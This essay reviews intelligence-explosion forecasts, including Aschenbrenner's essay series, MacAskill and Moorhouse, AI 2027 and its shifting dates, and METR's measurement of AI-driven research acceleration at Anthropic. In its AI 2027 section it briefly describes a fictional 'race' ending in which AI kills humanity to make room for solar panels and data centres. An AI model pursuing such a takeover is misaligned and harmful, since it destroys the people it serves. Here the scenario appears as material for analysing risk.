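AI effort grows at the same rate throughout, but the total barely changes until AI has nearly caught up with people, and then it rises sharply. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore don't need to assume that AI progress will accelerate, but they do need to assume that AI can eventually substitute for human researchers in almost all the thinking that research involves, because adding the two columns together makes no sense if AI can only assist people.

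"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. The increase is so large because new discoveries get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The paper raises the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In its conservative scenario, companies can no longer increase the computing power of training runs, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Once AI research effort matches human effort, it still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times in a decade. In the aggressive scenario, it grows a hundred trillion times in a decade.

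The margin is large enough that the conclusion holds despite large errors in the inputs, though not errors of any size. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, research effort would still grow much faster than it does now. That is true, but at the slower rate of 24% a year, AI effort would grow only about ninefold in a decade, far short of 600-fold.

In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", MacAskill and Moorhouse give much vaguer dates than Aschenbrenner does. They expect AI to match human research effort within two decades, and say it could do so well within one. They think an intelligence explosion by 2100 is more likely than not, and that one could quite possibly start in the next ten years. They give about even odds that using AI to do research on AI software would lead to accelerating progress, which Aschenbrenner treats as the most likely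 outcome.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are also more open about how uncertain the trends are. Their central estimate is that the computing power behind leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, but they note that Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Over four years, that range gives anything from a fivefold to a 19,000-fold increase.

### Do school years measure anything?

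A few months after Aschenbrenner's series appeared, Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that its case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The most obvious is its scale of school years. Aschenbrenner himself called the comparison with human intelligence "difficult and flawed". A model's position on the scale depends on which abilities one compares. GPT-4 knew more law and medicine than any teenager, yet it could not remember last week's conversation or take charge of a simple errand, as many children can.

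Even if the labels are fair, the forecast assumes that equal gains in effective compute bring equal steps up the school scale. Nobody has a unit of ability that could confirm this, and the two earlier steps, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, are very little evidence about a third. The school scale also has no level that corresponds to inventing new kinds of AI.

Exam scores are better evidence because they are at least measurements. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best models' scores rose from about 5% in 2021 to over 90% in 2024, far faster than forecasters had expected. Aschenbrenner predicted that models would master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two. By March 2025, the best models outscored experts with PhDs on it. But as MacAskill and Moorhouse admit, those models were not close to replacing the experts. Multiple-choice exams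 don't test whether a model can choose good questions and persist for months, as research requires.

MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on such benchmark scores when they argue that AI could soon match human researchers. Their critics reply that developers may have trained models on the test questions, and that models with high scores often do poorly on unfamiliar problems. In 2025 they could point to a new mathematics test on which the best model scored 25% and the others less than 5%. This example soon became outdated, as AI systems have now produced original, computer-checked proofs that leading mathematicians accept. The general worry about benchmarks is still reasonable, and the way to settle it is to look at what AI actually contributes to research.

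### Chips, data and experiments

Aschenbrenner thought a shortage of training text was the most likely thing to break his trend. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large archive of the public web contains only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Developers can train a model on the same text repeatedly, but after about 16 passes it gains almost nothing. He saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

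He guessed that companies would get around the problem by having models practise. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first imitated human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself, and he hoped for an equivalent in language and reasoning. Companies soon found one in training models to reason by trial and error. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse reported signs that this method accounted for a growing share of progress, and that adding more text and computing to the first stage of training was bringing smaller gains than before, much as sceptics had predicted.

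Electricity and money are harder limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before they run into power shortages and other constraints, probably well within a decade. After that, the forecast relies on better algorithms and on more chips for running models.

The hardest problem for Aschenbrenner's second step is that artificial researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. He credits the best version of this objection to his friend James Bradbury. Universities already employ tens of thousands of AI researchers, but these researchers contribute little to the leading models. Bradbury attributes this to their lack of computing power. If he is right, a hundred million artificial researchers without extra chips might not contribute much either.

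Aschenbrenner replies that most academics worked on other topics and did not know the companies' unpublished methods. He adds that artificial researchers would get more out of each experiment because they could spend a month checking code before running it, test ideas on small models and learn to predict which experiments will fail. His colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments would save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects. This makes a tenfold speed-up believable, but only if artificial researchers are numerous and have good judgement.

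His evidence that research would keep producing gains is weaker. Algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the number of relevant researchers at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. Efficiency therefore doubled twice for each doubling of effort, well above the one-for-one rate that accelerating growth needs in Eth and Davidson's model. But on Aschenbrenner's trend, training runs also grew about 100-fold in those four years. Some of the progress probably came from bigger experiments, and the stock of chips would stay the same in an explosion driven by software alone.

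Many experiments outside AI involve patients, chemicals or particle accelerators, which can slow progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that the pace of technology is an average, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress in medicine. This is arithmetically correct, but it changes what a "century of progress" means. Their list of what the last century brought includes penicillin, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons. A decade of rapid progress in mathematics, with ordinary progress in medicine and engineering, would be far less disruptive than that century was.

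### Disputes over the growth of AI effort

Critics of MacAskill and Moorhouse also reject the comparison between 25-fold and 4% growth. The AI figure includes better chips and software, while the human figure counts only people and leaves out the better tools they get every year. The objection to the ratio is fair, but it hardly affects the conclusion, because even if better tools added an extra 10% a year, human effort would still grow very slowly by comparison.

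More importantly, the AI trends depend on one another. If algorithms stop improving, investors will probably buy fewer chips, so several trends could fail together. The critics also expected an S-curve, and in 2025 they saw early signs of a slowdown when GPT-4.5, an expensive model, was only modestly better than its predecessors. One of the paper's authors replied that computing power had already grown by about eight orders of magnitude, so it was reasonable to expect some more growth. He agreed that GPT-4.5 was disappointing and thought that short timelines looked less likely than they had six months or a year earlier.

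There is also little evidence for a self-sustaining software loop. The study that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite covers four narrow kinds of software, including image recognition and programs that solve logic puzzles, and it warns that all its estimates have serious flaws. One of the two later put the chance of a software-only explosion at perhaps 40%, but stressed that their paper's main claim does not depend on one and that they had not predicted AGI by 2030. The paper's conservative scenario supports the first point, because it has no such loop. However, that scenario starts only once AI has matched human researchers, and the paper gives much less evidence for that milestone than for what would follow it.

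### How the 2024 predictions have fared

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about the AI industry have mostly held up. He expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026. According to the newsletter *Supersonic Tsunami*, five American companies alone have committed about $690 billion to capital spending this year, most of it for AI. His prediction that models would improve by using more computation to answer each question came true within months.

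Growth on other measures was slower than he forecast. His trend implied a training cluster of about 300,000 top-end chips by mid-2025, but the largest known clusters had between 100,000 and 150,000. He expected the leading company's AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and in March it was about $60 billion. These forecasts were off by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the uncertainty in his forecast of effective compute.

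In *Leopold Aschenbrenner: Situational Awareness Two Years On*, Philipp Dubach (2026) counts eight confirmed predictions about technology and infrastructure and eight failed ones about politics and economics. He concludes that extending a trend works for investment and computing power but not for elections or governments. Aschenbrenner argued that only natural gas could power the largest American clusters, and Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that Meta has since ordered ten gas plants for a single data centre.

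Dubach's count is a little generous because it lists the move of AI chips to the Gulf as a success. Aschenbrenner was arguing against such a move when he asked whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. He was right that it might happen, but his warning did not prevent it, and companies are now building a data centre there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts.

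He also expected companies to keep their best ideas secret, which would make it much harder for developers of openly available models to compete. But in 2026 the best Chinese open models were only months behind the leading models. One possible reason is that developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers without knowing how the stronger model was built.

Some of his predictions are difficult to score. According to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024), he wrote that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. Reviewers that spring knew of no such theft, but one could have gone undetected.

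The prediction of AGI by 2027 could still come true, with a year to go. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has come to expect something similar slightly later. In May, he wrote in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that AI would not do all AI research in 2026, but that within a year or two a model, at least one behind the leading edge, might train its own successor from start to finish. Like Vinge, he thinks the future beyond that point is almost impossible to forecast.

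In his slower schedule, Aschenbrenner expected a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, closely matches this. The estimate is much weaker evidence for the tenfold speed-up he expected by 2028–29, because he expected that speed only once AI could do the research without people, who still choose and check much of it.

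## The "AI 2027" scenario and its changing forecasts

"Situational Awareness" extended trends to AGI and then sketched what might follow. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, presented what might follow as a detailed story with dates, company budgets and two endings. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project. He wrote the scenario with Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster, and two other researchers, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned the drafts into readable prose.

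Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he foresaw models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not come. The team wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw that draft away and started again. It also ran about 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team saw a lack of good scenarios that tried to follow events from start to finish.

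### The story

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company a few months ahead of its rivals. In 2025 its agents can order a burrito but often make mistakes, while more specialised agents begin to change programming. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world for Agent-1, a model that takes 200 times as much computing to train as GPT-4 did.

Alexander summarised the rest of the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and AI surpasses human level around mid-year. The American government forms a closer relationship with the AI companies, similar to the one it has with defence contractors. China steals the leading model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and almost keeps pace. Both countries cut corners on safety because each fears losing, and machines run most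 of the economy by about 2029.

In the "race" ending, AI kills everyone in mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. The team then wrote a "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful path. Alexander expected that even if AI did what its makers wanted, power would go by default to a few dozen technology executives and government officials.

### Four milestones in nine months

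The story's pace comes from a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which assumes that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long the later steps would take. An AI qualifies as a superhuman coder if a company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

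A superhuman AI researcher can also do the rest of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any person at AI research, and a superintelligence is far better at every cognitive task.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Speed-up of AI software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
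| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times | |

The last column allows for diminishing returns, since each step would take people about five times as long as the one before. The steps still get shorter because the speed-up grows at least as fast as the difficulty. Nineteen years of human research would take nine months at 25 times the normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. If the speed rises steadily from 25 to 250 times, the step takes about four months.

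Kokotajlo and Lifland got the factor of 5 by considering how researchers spend their time. They supposed that a superhuman coder would speed up coding by about 100 times, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. For the factor of 25, they relied mostly on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations, and nobody could measure the two larger factors.

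*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* takes its title from the rule in computing behind Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If 1% of AI research had to continue at its old pace, research as a whole could become at most 100 times faster. A 250-fold speedup therefore requires AI to get around almost every delay, including the time it takes to run experiments.

The forecasts are much less certain than the story suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for how long the last step would take people without AI help runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the story, and their interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

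### METR's time horizon

The team made a separate forecast for the superhuman coder, using METR's measure of "time horizon". METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes. A model's 80% horizon is about one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

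In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extended the trend from there. METR had found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every three and a half months from 2024 on, based on a handful of models. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of four and a half months.

They also had to decide what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic guessed a month and a half of work, and Lifland guessed ten years. Lifland chose such a long horizon because real work often lacks the clear goals and quick feedback of METR's tasks, and because the people METR timed were new to the code. They took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own software than people who already knew it. Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years.

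Reaching Jurkovic's threshold from 15 minutes takes about 10 doublings, and reaching Lifland's takes a little over 16. If every doubling took four and a half months, AI would reach the first threshold in late 2028 and the second in the spring of 2031. Both dates are too late for the scenario, in which AI takes over coding in March 2027.

Two assumptions brought the dates forward. The first was that AI would speed up research even before it could take over all the coding. The second was that long tasks might be easier for AI than the trend implied, which would also shorten the doublings. Lifland gave the second a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. In that case, each doubling in their model took 10% less time than the one before.

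### The shrinking doublings

Much of the forecast depends on that 10%. The next table shows how long AI would take to go from 15 minutes in March 2025 to Lifland's ten years, excluding any speed-up from automated research and some smaller adjustments for cost and secrecy.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | April 2031 |
| 5% | 51 | June 2029 |
| 10% | 37 | April 2028 |
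| 15% | 28 | July 2027 |

A physicist who read the team's code objected that they had assumed the curve rather than derived it from the data. Lifland and Jurkovic had not explained why they chose 10%, and they had treated the figure as certain even though it was one of the most important in the model.

On the 10% curve, successive doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.6 months and so on. Together they never add up to more than 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Ord's theorem allows this because the doublings shorten by a constant percentage. If AI in March 2025 could only manage tasks of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the real figure, it would still reach a ten-year horizon on this curve only eight months later. When someone put 15 nanoseconds into the team's full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although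 the median moved to 2035.

An AI of finite ability could have an infinite time horizon if it handled tasks of every length about equally well. Lifland and Jurkovic made this argument, but acknowledged that an AI might never reach an infinite horizon under METR's definition, because success rates could keep falling as tasks get longer, as they do for people. The more serious problem with the forecast is that it barely depends on what AI can do today, so it makes little use of METR's measurements.

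The idea that each doubling would take less time than the last had some support. Someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month project, and the horizon had been growing faster since 2024. The critic answered that AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from, and that the recent speed-up could be a shift to a faster but steady pace.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tests that last point by fitting several curves to part of the data and checking how well each predicts the rest. Three of four measures, including METR's horizon, had sped up since 2023, apparently because of models trained to reason. Two straight trends, one following the other, predicted them best, which suggests a single change of pace. The critic was right that the data did not require a curve that keeps bending upwards, though they did not rule one out.

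### Corrections

The authors accepted several of the criticisms but maintained that their forecast was still the best published, and challenged others to do better. They withdrew one argument for shrinking doubling times, which was that companies had begun to release their models sooner after training. If companies used to wait longer, their internal progress was slower than the release dates suggest, so the change was evidence against shrinking doubling times.

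Lifland revised the model in May 2025. He treated the 10% figure as uncertain, and made shrinking doubling times less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones. He also improved how the model handles diminishing returns, which had the largest effect, moving the median by 13 months. Together, the changes moved his median from the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029.

He trusted a second method more, and its forecast moved from December 2028 to March 2030. This method estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours, and then added time for everything the benchmark leaves out, such as huge codebases and vague instructions.

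The team later found a bug in the code for this second method. If AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 today and 8.5 when it becomes a superhuman coder, the extra speed grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The team meant to interpolate this extra speed, which gives a speed-up of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code interpolated the whole factor and got 3.06. The bug made the median forecast for a superhuman coder about nine months too early.

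In April 2025, Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder was 2030, which already allowed for mistakes in the models that he didn't know about. Jurkovic's median was 2028. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027* project page, professional forecasters there agreed that "soon" was a serious possibility but gave it less weight than the AI Futures team did. The forecasters' combined median was 2033.

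### How the dates moved

At the end of 2025, the team replaced both methods with a single larger model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old models had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. Kokotajlo told a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog that his own forecast had shifted by about two years, from 2027 to 2029.

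The table gives the two main forecasters' medians, using the group's demanding definition of AGI. After 2025, the coding milestone changed from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder, which is slightly easier to achieve.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coding | about 2027 | 2030 |
| | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Coding | late 2029 | early 2032 |
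| | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Coding | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Both | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The larger model's forecasts still depended heavily on how quickly the time horizon's doubling time shrinks. In February 2026, METR published a deliberately simpler model, which forecast that 99% of AI research would be automated around 2032. That was later than both of Kokotajlo's dates at the time, and between Lifland's dates for coding and AGI.

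By April, new models had continued the fast trend in METR's data, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The AI Futures Project also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which shortens the forecast by up to about six months. A good part of the change in his forecast therefore came from lowering the requirement for an Automated Coder, not from faster progress.

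The team also checked its dates by comparing events with the story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was going about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the takeoff that the story fits into 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The 65% was an average over very different things, including benchmark scores, company revenue and data centres. The team estimated that AI's contribution to AI research, which drives the plot, had reached only 17% of the predicted level.

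In August the AI Futures Project raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. Some of the scenario had clearly not happened. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American companies were not as secure as the fictional OpenBrain. But the scenario's gap of about six months between China and the United States was close to one estimate of the real gap, which was seven months.

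The August update also relied less on the time horizon, because the team doubted that any particular horizon, or perhaps any finite one, corresponds to full automation of coding. It added forecasts based on coding uplift and on AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat encouraging because he had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. The team conceded that its existing views might still have influenced the choice of inputs.

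### What the title did

Alexander subtitled his introduction "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to 2028 while the team was writing, but the team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that was the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In November 2025 the authors added a note about this to the website.

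By then the scenario had become famous. Almost a million people visited the site within weeks, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio recommended it. According to Antena 3, US Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to it in a May 2025 interview about competition with China. Before publication, the team had sent a full draft to Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and well-known critic of AI hype. He called the scenario a work of fiction and dismissed some of its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense.

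When the longer forecasts appeared, newspapers treated them as a retreat. The Guardian's January 2026 story spread to other countries, and Romania's Antena 3 ran a headline saying the end was coming later. The headline of tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* (Croatian for "Is the AI apocalypse postponed?") claimed that Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027 and then changed his mind.

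He had not, since humanity survives until mid-2030 even in the story's worst ending, and 2027 is the year AI takes over AI research. Both articles explained further down that 2027 had been only the most likely date. But like The Independent, they compared this old mode with a new median, a mistake the team corrected on 27 January.

The correction was right, but "AI 2027" is partly to blame for the confusion. Its title names a single year, and a story has to happen on particular dates, so readers naturally took the year as the prediction. The format also hides how likely the alternatives are. On Lifland's and Jurkovic's own figures, a superhuman coder was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by then.

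The team still had influence in Washington after the bad press. The AI Futures Project notes that Kokotajlo testified before the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census on 30 September 2026.

### "In 2027 after all"

On 10 November 2026 the team published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed progress much. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

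The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic earlier that month. The team used it to calculate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. This is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which more productive employees do not increase. In February, AI's contribution to research had been the area furthest behind the scenario. Either it jumped within nine months, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

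The team then tried several ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up for each point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
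| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods start from METR's estimate. If progress at Anthropic is only 1.3 times as fast as before, which is the low end of METR's range, AI cannot have sped it up by a factor of 1.7, and much of the case for the new dates disappears.

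The February date is the least trustworthy. In August, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, so the team was relying on very unlikely runs. The date moved later when the team also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. The team tried to work out why the model had been wrong but came to no firm conclusion.

Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article reports that even most people who worry about such risks still thought the extreme dangers were more likely a few years away than a few months, and that one sceptic considered METR's report too incomplete to rely on. Naam attributes the gap between such forecasts and real work partly to the need for test tasks that a computer can mark as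 right or wrong.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought the new forecasts had moved in the right direction, but that people who changed their minds only after METR's report should have done so months earlier. He also warned against plans that work only if the decisive events happen in 2027, since a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. The team's own dates have moved this way, with Kokotajlo's median for AGI shifting almost three years later between April 2025 and January 2026, then about halfway back by April 2026.

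## What AI companies say about AI that builds AI, and what has been measured

"AI 2027" uses an invented company, OpenBrain, to show AI speeding up AI research. By autumn 2026, real companies were describing the same process in their own reports, with target dates and internal figures.

### From forecast to company goal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". It would consist of millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He did not expect it to transform the world in days, because experiments on cells and animals take time, data can be scarce and institutions change slowly. He predicted that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

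Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". He called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and raised the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year, or even a month. He expected people to adjust fairly calmly because they quickly get used to each new ability.

The limits Amodei describes mostly concern the world outside the computer. They are good reasons to expect slow drug trials, but they apply much less to AI research, which is largely writing code and running it on chips. Altman's claim about takeoff does concern AI research, but it is hard to test. Takeoff in the usual sense starts from roughly human-level AI, and no AI in June 2025 could match people in all areas. If the word also covers the years before human-level AI, almost any steady improvement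 counts as a takeoff.

Altman's prediction that 2026 would bring systems that produce original insights was easier to check, and in mathematics it came true. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), one upgraded OpenAI model answered long-standing questions one after another in a single chat thread.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its report *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, declared the first goal met. The report defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

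That definition doesn't specify how often the intern has to succeed. In the same report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Without a required success rate, the intern goal is easy to declare met, and the 2028 goal could be equally flexible. OpenAI describes the future researcher as working under human supervision, and admits it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

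The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the report never spelled out RSI (recursive self-improvement), and joked that it was OpenAI's "new AGI". By October, Google was talking about an "RSI treadmill". In November, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, Google DeepMind credited recursive self-improvement with advances in its Gemini models, and AI agents there already controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next models.

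People use the term for everything from AI assistance to a runaway process, and two researchers writing for METR (2026) complained that the different definitions had caused a lot of confusion.

### The September white paper

In late September 2026, company scientists and academics published a white paper warning about an intelligence explosion. They included the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the chief scientist of OpenAI, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic. Olson (2026) summarised the paper in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

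Its argument closely resembles Eth and Davidson's, and both involve an AI workforce equal to millions of top researchers. In one scenario, a year's worth of advances would take weeks. If that means four weeks, progress would be 13 times as fast as before.

The signatories called such an explosion far from certain. They said that shortages of computing power, research tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. Training time is a particular problem for the scenario in which a year of progress happens in weeks. If a new model takes months to train, most of the gains in those weeks would have to come from quicker improvements, such as better software tools or short rounds of additional training. Ord's analysis suggests that these would probably run out first.

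The white paper's most quoted line is that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Governments take months or years to pass a law or set up an inspectorate, so in the fast scenario they would have to prepare before the evidence was conclusive, while experts still disagreed.

This is a sound argument for preparing, but not evidence that an explosion is likely. It also supports some measures better than others. Incident reports and independent evaluators would be useful even if AI progress stayed gradual, whereas a long pause would be a large sacrifice if the danger turned out to be remote. The white paper recommends developing ways to pause or slow the automation of research if needed, which is a smaller step than pausing now.

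It also matters that people inside the companies signed in 2026, because they could see how their own research was changing. The bloggers who argued about this in 2008 had no access to a leading AI project, since hardly any existed. The signatories' agreement still doesn't settle how fast the process will go, and they did not claim that it did.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz reports that they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, and measures of how much code people wrote. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. By contrast, for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026),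 METR had ten working days of access to the model and tested it on five tasks.

METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Much of the case depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had previously estimated a speed-up of 1.7 without the newest models. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on only the released models, one could still argue that the pace changed just once, with a jump in the spring when Claude Mythos appeared.

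METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If progress has doubled in speed, that share means AI makes it about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on how one divides the gain. METR stressed that the 80% figure was very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

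The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano give more weight to those other causes. As Naam describes their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, and it is still unclear how much came from AI. This doesn't flatly contradict METR, because training compute is only one input, and companies can also spend more on chips for experiments, staff and data.

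The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic was behind the leading companies for part of it, and a company catching up can copy methods others have proved. METR listed this among the reasons its estimate might be too high. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% faster than METR measured for the earlier period, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

Another reason for caution is that the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI companies can train models on huge numbers of such tasks, so progress on vaguer work may be slower. However, METR thought it might have underestimated the effect if growth had sped up again very recently, or if automating more of the research brings further acceleration.

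METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and it said it was not confident in the conclusion.

### Better access, and something to sell

The companies know more about this than anyone else, and they have something to gain from what they report. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR did its work. A claim that its AI is building better AI is attractive to investors.

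Commercial interest also affects what the companies leave out. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

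That is a reasonable defence, but it leaves outsiders without the evidence they need most to check whether AI was the reason a score rose faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The companies also choose who reviews them, and experts quoted in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* see this as a threat to independence. But METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, so they were not trying to confirm what they already believed. Their finding deserves much more trust than a company's statement about itself, but less than a result other researchers could reproduce.

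Some of what the companies publish goes against their interest, and this is often the most informative material. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on perplexity, a measure of how well models predict text, that showed OpenAI's models improving steeply in 2026. The Free Press Journal reports that he attributed the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. He still thought that AI might bring a rush of basic advances in training "as soon as 2027".

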